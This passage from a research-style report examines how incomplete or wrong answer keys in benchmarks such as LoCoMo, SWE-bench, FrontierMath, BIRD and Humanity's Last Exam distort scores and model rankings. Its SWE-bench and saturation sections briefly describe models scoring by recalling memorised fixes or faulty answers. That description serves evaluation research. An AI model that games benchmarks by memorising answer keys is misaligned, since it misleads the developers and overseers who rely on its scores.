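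Filler from real documents on one subject is more likely than random chat to contain a second defensible answer. Lior, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SEAM*, a benchmark of multi-document tasks, that different authors often repeat the same information and contradict each other. Two news reports on one earthquake may both give a death toll, and the later figure may be higher. If the question builder read only one report, the key contains only one of two defensible answers.

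Wu and colleagues revised their histories in September 2025, eleven months after the release, "to prevent interference on answer correctness". Their announcement links to a list of the changes but does not give the number of affected questions. According to the description of a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the new version removes noisy sessions that interfered with the answers. For a study called *Context Rot*, researchers made another version, also on Hugging Face, from which they removed ambiguous questions and answers. One remaining answer allows for two readings, giving the total driving time for three trips as 15 hours, or 30 hours for the round trips.

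Wu and colleagues also provide a version of each question with only the evidence sessions. If a model is marked right on this version but wrong with the full history, the filler has either distracted it or changed the right answer. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the history to tell which happened. The retrieval part of the test has the same weakness as a search collection, because it counts only the marked sessions as relevant.

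### Audits of LoCoMo

LoCoMo, another test of chatbot memory, consists of long conversations between two named people over many sessions. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), evaluations usually use 1,540 of its 1,986 questions. The sessions of a conversation belong together, but the answer key is still based on selected evidence, and other sessions can support a different answer.

*Mnemosyne* (2025), a paper on a memory system, describes a key that sums up a speaker's personality in a few adjectives taken from marked sessions. Other sessions support words such as "inspiring, strong, passionate", but the language model that judges the answers marks these wrong. Zep, which sells a competing memory system, describes a question that asks when someone went camping, although the person camped in both July and August. Zep has an interest in questioning the benchmark, but anyone can check such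 cases in the published conversations.

The available counts cover wrong reference answers, which a later section treats in detail. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports 99 errors in an audit of all 1,540 questions, or 6.4%, which limits a perfect system to about 93.6%. In 24 cases, the question attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked the answers to 314 LoCoMo questions and found errors in the key for 19, or 6.1%. Both counts mainly cover wrong people, wrong dates and unsupported facts. The share of questions on which a correct answer can be marked wrong is probably higher, because the key may also omit valid answers.

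The judge affects how many of these errors change a score. In the test by penfieldlabs, the language model that commonly scores LoCoMo accepted 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on the right topic, but it rejected about 89% of wrong names and dates. A vague answer may therefore pass even when the key is faulty, while a correct date will usually be marked wrong if the key has the wrong date.

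Another gap comes from the 446 questions that the usual evaluation leaves out. The conversation does not contain their answers, so the correct response is to refuse. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of memory tests, describes a scoring script, distributed with the memory system Mem0, that marks every reply wrong if the reference answer is empty. If all 446 reference answers are empty, a perfect system scored on the full set with this script gets at most 1,540 out of 1,986, or 77.5%.

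None of these audits shows whether a complete key would change the ranking of memory systems. *LazyMem* reports that its two variants stayed ahead of the other systems after the judge's mistakes were corrected, but the 19 faulty reference answers were left in the score. Many of the published rankings are unreliable in any case. Penfield's *Proposal* reports that 56% of the comparisons between systems on individual categories of LoCoMo questions are indistinguishable from noise.

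### Size of the effect and changes in ranking

The changes below are in points of F1 for relation extraction and average precision for object detection.

| Benchmark and systems | Change in score on the more complete key | Pairs of systems that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| DocRED, four models retrained on the new data | +13.6 to +14.4 | 0 of 6 |
| DocRED, eight sets of GPT-5.2 outputs | −5.7 to +0.2 | 9 of 28 |
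| COCO, six detectors | −5.2 to −0.1 | 2 of 15 |
| Pascal VOC, six detectors | −7.0 to −3.6 | 1 of 15 |
| KITTI, six detectors | −51.2 to +10.2 | 3 of 15 |
| Cityscapes, six detectors | +2.2 to +9.6 | 3 of 15 |

The share of items missing from a key does not reliably predict how much the ranking changes when the key is corrected. DocRED lacked 65% of its triples, yet four models that had learned from the same gaps kept their order. Cityscapes lacked only 11% of its objects, but Grounding DINO still overtook two detectors. Rankings changed most where one system had learned the key's omissions and another had not, as with RT-DETR and Grounding DINO on KITTI, or where one method deleted triples and another added them, as with Self-Refine and rule feedback.

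An incomplete key can also inflate a system's score, because systems miss many of the same items as the annotators, and these omissions don't lower the score until someone completes the key. This is why GPT-5.2 and most of the detectors on COCO and Pascal VOC scored lower on better keys, even though some of their supposed errors turned out to be correct.

For search and the memory tests, the direction of the error is clear but its size is not. In both, systems lose marks for finding valid items outside the marked set, as with links across a join. Wu and colleagues have published both the original and the cleaned histories of LongMemEval, so anyone can run several models on both versions and count the questions where the answers or the order of the models change. Unlike in the rescoring of DocRED, each model would have to answer again, because the cleaning changed the texts as well as the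 key.

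## Simulated artefacts and the stability of rankings

Re-annotation takes hundreds of hours of human work. With less work, researchers can deliberately add errors to an existing answer key, or remove part of it, and score the same outputs again. They know exactly what they changed, but the result is informative only if the changes resemble the artefacts in real keys.

### Shifted boxes in driving data

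Self-driving cars detect objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A rotating LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car on a motorway moves about 3 metres in that time. Driving datasets give each scan one reference time, and the answer key should show where every object was at that moment. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators had apparently fitted boxes to the laser points without considering when the sensor recorded them.

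They wrote a program that estimates each object's speed and turning and moves its box accordingly. In the ten fastest sequences of Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset, the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres along the direction of travel and 0.18 metres across it. Correcting the whole dataset would have taken too much computing time, so they simulated the effect on scores. They treated the original validation key as correct, shifted its boxes by random amounts of this size and rescored a published detector, VoxelNeXt. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point loss is about twice VoxelNeXt's lead over the previous best detector, FSD, which had scored 28.2.

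The experiment does not show that the wrong detector is ahead, because nobody rescored FSD, which would presumably have lost points too. The simulated shifts were also random, whereas real errors in Argoverse 2 mostly push the box forward and grow with speed. A detector trained on boxes with the same forward shift can learn to reproduce it, which it could not do with random shifts, and would then lose few points when scored against the faulty boxes. The simulated shifts were also sized from fast-moving objects, so they are probably too large for the dataset as a whole. The 4.5-point loss therefore shows how sensitive the score is to misplaced boxes, but real errors may lower it much less.

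### Removing one system's judgements

Search researchers have run the opposite experiment since the 1990s, rescoring a contributor to the pool after removing the relevant documents that only it found. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists results for collections from TREC, an annual series of search evaluations. The average change in score was between 0.5% and 2.2% for four older English collections, about as much as scores change when different people judge the documents. It was 6.3% and 8.0% for two collections with queries and documents in different languages.

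A small average loss across systems can hide a large loss for one of them. One system run on the AQUAINT collection of about a million news articles built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other system had put in the pool. Without those documents in the pool, its mean average precision would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of about 24%. The next largest loss was 12%, and all the others were 8% or less.

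Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. So many articles contained the words in a topic's title that they crowded relevant articles with other wording out of the pool. The missing judgements were therefore concentrated among the documents that an unusual system would find. The test detected this only because such a system had taken part.

*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) simulated pools filled only by traditional systems and found that they can bias the evaluation of neural search systems, which match meaning as well as words. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) tested for this bias on a real collection, TREC-8 from 1999. TREC assessors judged new documents from five modern systems, three of them neural. The vast majority of these documents were irrelevant,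 and Kendall's τ between the system rankings under the old and expanded relevance judgments was above 0.99.

The two results are compatible because the pools differed. TREC-8 had a large budget, deep pools and several contributors who searched by hand. The 2020 paper studied newer collections, such as the one from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track, whose organisers pooled only the top ten results of each system. Conversational search has larger gaps in its judgements, because systems can interpret a conversation in many ways. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, removed one team's contribution at a time from two such collections. This left an average of 7.6 documents unjudged in the collection with 38 systems and 18.6 in the one with 28.

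Most of these studies summarise stability with Kendall's τ, and search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if τ is 0.9 or more. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), for example, reports values of 0.90 to 0.93 between rankings from machine-made judgements and from the reference key. With 16 systems there are 120 pairs, so a τ of 0.90 means that six pairs changed order. These could be scattered swaps between nearly equal systems, or one system could have dropped six places while the other 15 kept their order. An artefact that penalises one unusual system produces the second pattern, but τ is the same in both cases.

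For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), new assessors rejudged the documents of the 2019 Deep Learning Track. Their disagreements with the original assessors did not affect the overall ranking of systems, but some models scored substantially lower with the new judgments. The paper suggests that the best scores on a heavily reused collection may require overfitting to one interpretation of relevance.

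### Wrong labels in image classification

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is the best-known study of how label errors affect model rankings. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, and five crowd workers checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. In ImageNet's validation set, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels and agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of those.

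Correcting these labels hardly changed the order of 34 published models. On the 1,428 corrected images alone, however, the order nearly reversed. NASNet-large, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues attribute this to larger models reproducing systematic labelling mistakes more closely.

They then simulated a noisier dataset by removing correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of images with corrected labels. When that share rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still ranked higher on the uncorrected ones. Reaching 9% means removing roughly 70% of the correctly labelled images, so ImageNet itself is far from the point where the two models swap places.

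How the images were selected also affects the reversal. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag labels, and the workers saw its preferred label as the alternative. ResNet-50 therefore tended to be right where the key was wrong on the 1,428 images, which favours it and probably similar models such as ResNet-18. The algorithm was unlikely to flag an error that ResNet-50 shared with the key. Experts who examined a sample of the unflagged images found problems with 16% of them, so the full set of errors is much larger, and its effect on the ranking of the models is unknown.

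### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they have worked anyway. His main evidence is that models' scores change from one dataset to another but their order mostly does not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

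*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides similar evidence from a newly collected ImageNet test set. The top 13 models scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower on one version of the new set than on the original, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among a model's five best guesses. None of them moved more than one place in the ranking.

A theorem supports the idea that noisy labels are good enough for ranking. Benchmark builders usually collect several labels per item and take the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a fixed and large enough budget of labels, it is better to label more items once each when the aim is to find the better of two models on a yes-or-no task.

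Suppose the budget is 1,500 labels and each annotator is right 80% of the time. The builder can label 1,500 items once, or label 500 items three times and take the majority, which raises the share of correct labels to 89.6%. Suppose also that the two models have true accuracies of 85% and 80%, and that all errors are independent. The better model scores higher about 98% of the time with 1,500 single labels and about 95% of the time with 500 majority labels. The cleaner labels widen the expected gap from 3 points to 4, but the gap varies more on a test with a third as many items.

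The theorem holds when the number of items is sufficiently large, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception for smaller numbers. It is not known whether the result extends to more than two possible labels. The theorem applies only to ranking, so a builder who needs a model's exact accuracy still needs clean labels.

Hardt himself limits the argument about stable rankings. The argument comes from a period when researchers trained every model on the same known data for a single task. Language models learn from large parts of the internet, so one model's training data may include more material like the test than another's. Their benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top.

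### Coreference models on seven benchmarks

Porada and colleagues tested four models on seven English datasets to see whether coreference benchmarks rank models in the same order. Two of the models, LinkAppend and the smaller LingMess, were trained on OntoNotes. LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of the five datasets whose annotation rules differ from those of OntoNotes. On LitBank, LingMess was ahead, with a CoNLL F1 of 65.5 against 64.3.

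Porada and colleagues suggest that LingMess benefited from finding fewer mentions, since LitBank's answer key covers only some entity types. This is plausible, but LitBank's test set has only ten excerpts, so chance could also explain the 1.2-point gap. Porada's thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, treats such disagreements as a lack of convergent validity, the requirement that different measurements of the same ability agree.

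The clearest disagreement appears when the scores are broken down by mention type. Porada and colleagues trained LingMess separately on OntoNotes, whose rules exclude most links between generic phrases such as "trees", and on PreCo, whose rules include them. The table gives the CoNLL F1 for all mentions and a B-cubed F1 for generic phrases only. OntoGUM is a corpus converted to the OntoNotes rules. Phrase Detectives contains mainly reference texts, ARRAU mainly news, and MMC mainly television dialogue.

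| Test set | All mentions, trained on OntoNotes | All mentions, trained on PreCo | Generic phrases, trained on OntoNotes | Generic phrases, trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 80.9 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 14.0 |
| OntoGUM | 66.7 | 52.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| PreCo | 64.5 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Phrase Detectives | 70.8 | 60.9 | 8.3 | 42.9 |
| LitBank | 65.5 | 50.9 | 5.7 | 16.5 |
| ARRAU | 59.4 | 53.5 | 7.3 | 48.4 |
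| MMC | 61.4 | 55.6 | 16.6 | 53.0 |

For all mentions, the version trained on OntoNotes scores higher on every dataset except PreCo, which fits Hardt's view that rankings carry over between datasets. For generic phrases, it scores higher only on the two datasets that follow OntoNotes rules and lower on the other five, so OntoNotes and ARRAU give opposite rankings. This reversal doesn't show in the overall score because generic phrases make up only 6% of the mentions in OntoNotes and 15% in ARRAU.

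### Errors that depend on the model

Hardt's argument and the coreference results differ on whether errors in the key are independent of how good a model is. Dorner and Hardt make this condition precise in a theorem, which assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right. The theorem also assumes that an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. They list a violation of the first assumption among the exceptions to their advice, and recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample to check that the errors are random and not biased.

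Label errors in ImageNet partly violate the condition, since larger models repeat some of the key's mistakes, but such errors are too rare there to change the ranking. Missing links across joins violate it completely. Suppose that two models decide whether each pair of mentions in a set of joined texts corefers. Model L links mentions across joins, and model S does not. Only L is right on 100 pairs, 60 of them across joins, and only S is right on 50. The joined key is wrong on the 60 pairs across joins, so it marks S correct on them, and it is right on the other 90. L therefore scores 40 on these 150 pairs and S scores 110, which turns L's true lead of 50 pairs into a deficit of 70.

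Labelling more joined texts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Majority votes would not help either, because every annotator who follows the instruction to mark links within one document leaves out the same links.

The ranking stays the same if the models being compared link across joins equally well, or if none of them do. This may be why such an artefact can go unnoticed for years, until some systems learn to make those links.

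## Audits of language-model benchmarks

In 2026, several companies and research groups checked well-known language-model tests item by item. Depending on the test, they found faults in one sixth to nearly two thirds of the items. Some also corrected the items and rescored models, which makes it possible to see whether the faults change the models' ranking or only lower every score.

### Hidden requirements in coding tests

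SWE-bench collects bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects on GitHub. A model gets one of these and the project's code, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. The answer key is the set of tests that the project's programmers wrote when they solved the problem themselves. The changed code has to pass all of these tests, which the model isn't given.

Programmers write such tests to check their own solutions, so many are too specific. To remove tasks with this fault, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark became a standard measure of language models' progress in programming. By early 2026 the highest score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

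When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

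In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task asks for a fix to a program that draws diagrams of code but ignores the code's type annotations. The original fix added a function, `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, although the task description never mentions it. A correct solution that has no function with that name fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description didn't mention. One task comes from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but its description covers only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

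The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best score was only 2.7 points lower. But 83.6% is not a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

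OpenAI then tested whether models remembered the tasks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each one for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the description leaves out.

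Strict tests can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, as well as lower both scores. If two models write equally good code, the one that has memorised more of the original fixes scores higher. The 31 tasks alone account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

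### The replacement: SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and for which it had found fewer signs of memorised answers. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter read the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents that could run each project's code investigated every task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

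Three of the four main kinds of fault can make a model lose points for good work: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth is tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents judged it so in 4.1%.

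Models sometimes pass broken tasks. If no model could pass the tasks with the other three kinds of fault, the highest possible score would be about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents', but the best model scored 80.3%. Perhaps it guessed or remembered the unstated requirements. We therefore can't correct a score by dividing it by the share of sound tasks.

Neither audit reports model scores on the sound tasks alone, so neither shows whether removing the faulty tasks would change the models' ranking. The share of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may be higher than 34.1%, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

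### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the scorer compares that answer with the answer key. The reasoning earns no credit, so a correct solution is marked wrong if the key is wrong.

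In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final share as 42%. In the new version of 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, which contains the 50 hardest problems. These changes affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, so errors were no more common among the hardest problems.

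Epoch AI announced that the corrections to FrontierMath had raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on Backlist, which collects posts about AI. Epoch AI had recomputed scores for a selection of notable models, so the similarity in rankings may not hold for weaker ones.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency, puts GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 at about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after. The corrections alone can hardly explain so large a rise. The old score is about 17 of the tier's 48 private problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 that remained, or 71%. It probably also solved some unchanged problems on the second attempt that it had failed on the first.

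Scores after a repair also depend on which models get rerun. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI had already repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty scorer, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. Five model versions, all from OpenAI, had solved it. The other had a faulty statement, so models had to answer the corrected version. Epoch AI reran only models that had scored above 10% on the tier, so weaker models had no chance to gain credit for the problem, which is worth about 2 percentage points.

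### Database queries and the missing DISTINCT

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The scorer runs both the system's query and the one in the answer key, and gives credit if the results match. The *SALUS* estimate quoted earlier put the error rate in the key of BIRD's development set at 37%. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) counted 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from that set, as faulty. They also counted as faulty 76 of the 121 questions with a public key (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, another widely used benchmark.

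Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to test each answer key by running its own queries on the database. People checked every fault it reported and looked for similar ones in other questions. They counted a question as faulty if its key did not fit the question, the data or the relevant specialist knowledge, or if the question had several reasonable readings. In one case, the annotators had taken "K-12", the American term for kindergarten through twelfth grade, to mean grades 1 to 12. In seven Spider questions, systems had to remove quotation marks from the output to get credit, although the questions did not ask for this.

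They then drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full 1,534-question development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions of the sample. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower.

CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On 12 questions, changing only the key's query turned its answer from wrong to right, and on 11 of them CHESS's original query matched the corrected key. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT when counting. Suppose a shop wants to know how many customers bought a bicycle, and its database has one row per order. COUNT alone counts a customer with three orders three times, whereas COUNT with DISTINCT counts each customer once. CHESS had included DISTINCT, so its total differed from the key's, and the scorer marked it wrong.

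SFT CodeS-15B, a model with additional training for text-to-SQL, had the largest relative drop, from 56% to 52%. On two questions it had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had, and it lost credit for them when Jin and Zhu corrected the answer key. It may have learned this from training data with the same mistake, but two questions are too few to tell. Most of its losses came from ten questions where both the wording and the key had changed.

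The ranking of the systems changed a great deal. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. GSR fell from fourth to 13th although its score rose slightly, because most of the others gained more. Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions was 0.32, which could be due to chance. The small sample is not the main reason for the change, because the rankings on the 100 original questions and on the full development set had a correlation of 0.85.

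Errors in the key account for only part of the change. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 questions and changed the background information for 17, so the systems had to answer again, and some did better with the new wording than others. In a separate test, people corrected only the queries in the key, not the wording of the questions. The resulting ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. Different ways of repairing the same 100 questions can therefore produce quite different rankings.

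The rankings probably moved more here than in FrontierMath because these systems are built for this kind of benchmark, and some have trained on data annotated in the same way. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, so systems have little opportunity to learn the errors in its answer key. This fits the relation extraction and object detection results, where correcting the key changed rankings most when some systems had learned its errors and others had not.

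### Humanity's Last Exam

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam with a large group of expert contributors. It has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that models were already scoring over 90% on popular older exams. The makers chose questions that the leading models of the time failed.

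Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, connects the exam's errors to its rule of keeping only questions that models fail. An easy question with a wrong answer key passes this filter because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong, as in the image benchmarks built the same way. Reviewers could have caught such questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each one and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

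FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers. According to Ríos, the research supported about half of the answers, and the other 20% depended on interpretation.

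Scale AI then did its own check of a health-focused part of the exam and found an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% under a stricter rule that flags a question if even one expert dissents. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from the rule for settling disagreements.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, though some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid for the other 689.

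The most common fault in the answer key was an incorrect answer. For example, one question asked about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was what share of the drafted words the larger model should accept if both models are the same. In theory it accepts all of them, because the two models give every word the same probability. The key put the rate below 100% because of small numerical differences between calculations on the hardware, so a model that gave the theoretical answer got no credit.

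Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. "Edited questions" in the table are those with a change to the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
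| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The gains given in the paper's text differ from these by up to about one point. Every model scored higher, and their ranking on the full exam stayed the same, except that one tie became a lead of 0.6 points. On the edited questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

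For most of the models, the gain on the full exam is about 26% of the gain on the edited questions, so the edited questions must make up about 26% of the exam. We can use that share to calculate scores on the unedited questions. Grok 4.1 Fast solved about 24% of the unedited questions but 43% of the edited ones after the repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 40% and 52%. The repaired questions were thus easier than the others, at least for these models, as we would expect if wrong answers in the answer key had let easy questions into the exam.

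Other explanations are possible. The unedited questions include the 689 unresolved ones, some of which probably have wrong answer keys that lower scores. The models that checked the questions could also have influenced the repairs, because the experts who made the final decisions had seen the models' answers. A key that leans towards those answers would raise the scores of similar models.

The faulty questions also distorted calibration error, which measures the gap between how sure a model is of its answers and how often it is right. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the edited questions fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Part of its apparent overconfidence came from being sure of correct answers that had been marked wrong.

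The makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have since issued HLE-Diamond, a smaller set that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as refined and updated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions in it. Comparing a model's scores on the two exams would not isolate the effect of the errors in the original, because the selection of questions also changed. Isolating it would require scoring the model on the old and new versions of the same questions.

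### Why faulty items matter more near the top

Errors in the key matter more as models improve, as in the earlier example of a model with a true error rate of 2%. To calculate the effect in general, suppose that the scorer marks every answer to a faulty item wrong. If a share e of the items is faulty and a model solves a share a of the sound ones, the share of its failures that are on faulty items is

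e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The middle column of the table below corresponds to SWE-bench Verified, and the last column is close to the old FrontierMath.

| Sound items solved | 5% of items faulty | 16% of items faulty | 40% of items faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 28% | 57% |
| 80% | 21% | 49% | 77% |
| 90% | 34% | 66% | 87% |
| 95% | 51% | 79% | 93% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% | 99% |

Faulty items also make real progress look smaller. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on the sound items makes a tenth as many mistakes on them. If 16% of the items are faulty, its score rises only from 75.6% to 83.2%, and its failure rate seems to fall by less than a third. A developer might conclude that the improvement was minor, or that the last 17% of the tasks need a different kind of model.

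Faulty problems can make a benchmark look harder than it is. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, as the Chinese news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Since 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, a model that solved all the others would have scored about 62% on the old version.

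Humanity's Last Exam may be near the same point. If about 26% of the original questions are faulty and a model earns credit on up to a fifth of those, as the models in the table did, a perfect model would score at most about 79%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The 26% estimate is rough because it comes from text-only questions and includes every edited question as faulty, but many of the model's remaining failures are probably correct answers.

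When a model is strong, its disagreement with the answer key is often a reason to check the key. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with the tools a physicist would have. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The scorer, which looks only at the final answer, at first marked several of these wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. If there had been four such answers, the first score would have been 90% instead of 98%, and four of the five apparent failures would have been errors in the key.

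The makers of TheoPhysEval did not filter out problems that agents could solve, so their selection did not favour wrong reference answers, as the selection for Humanity's Last Exam did. Some wrong answers got in anyway. Experts who regraded answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found broken evaluations in other physics benchmarks, and concluded that models had nearly saturated the leading benchmarks.

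Once a model solves almost all the sound items, it can only raise its score further by matching the answer key on the faulty ones, for instance by memorising it. Small gains in the best score are then weak evidence of progress, and a model with a small lead may just have seen more of the answers.

### Who audits, and which items

The shares found in these audits are hard to compare, because the auditors chose the items differently and had different ideas of a fault.

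| Benchmark | Auditor | Items reviewed | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Tests or descriptions that make a task nearly impossible | 59% of these, 16% of the benchmark |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 flagged tasks | Strict or lax tests, missing or misleading requirements | 27% to 34% of the benchmark |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems | Errors that led to a correction or removal | 42% |
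| BIRD Mini-Dev | Jin and Zhu | All 498 questions | Wrong key or ambiguous question | 53% |
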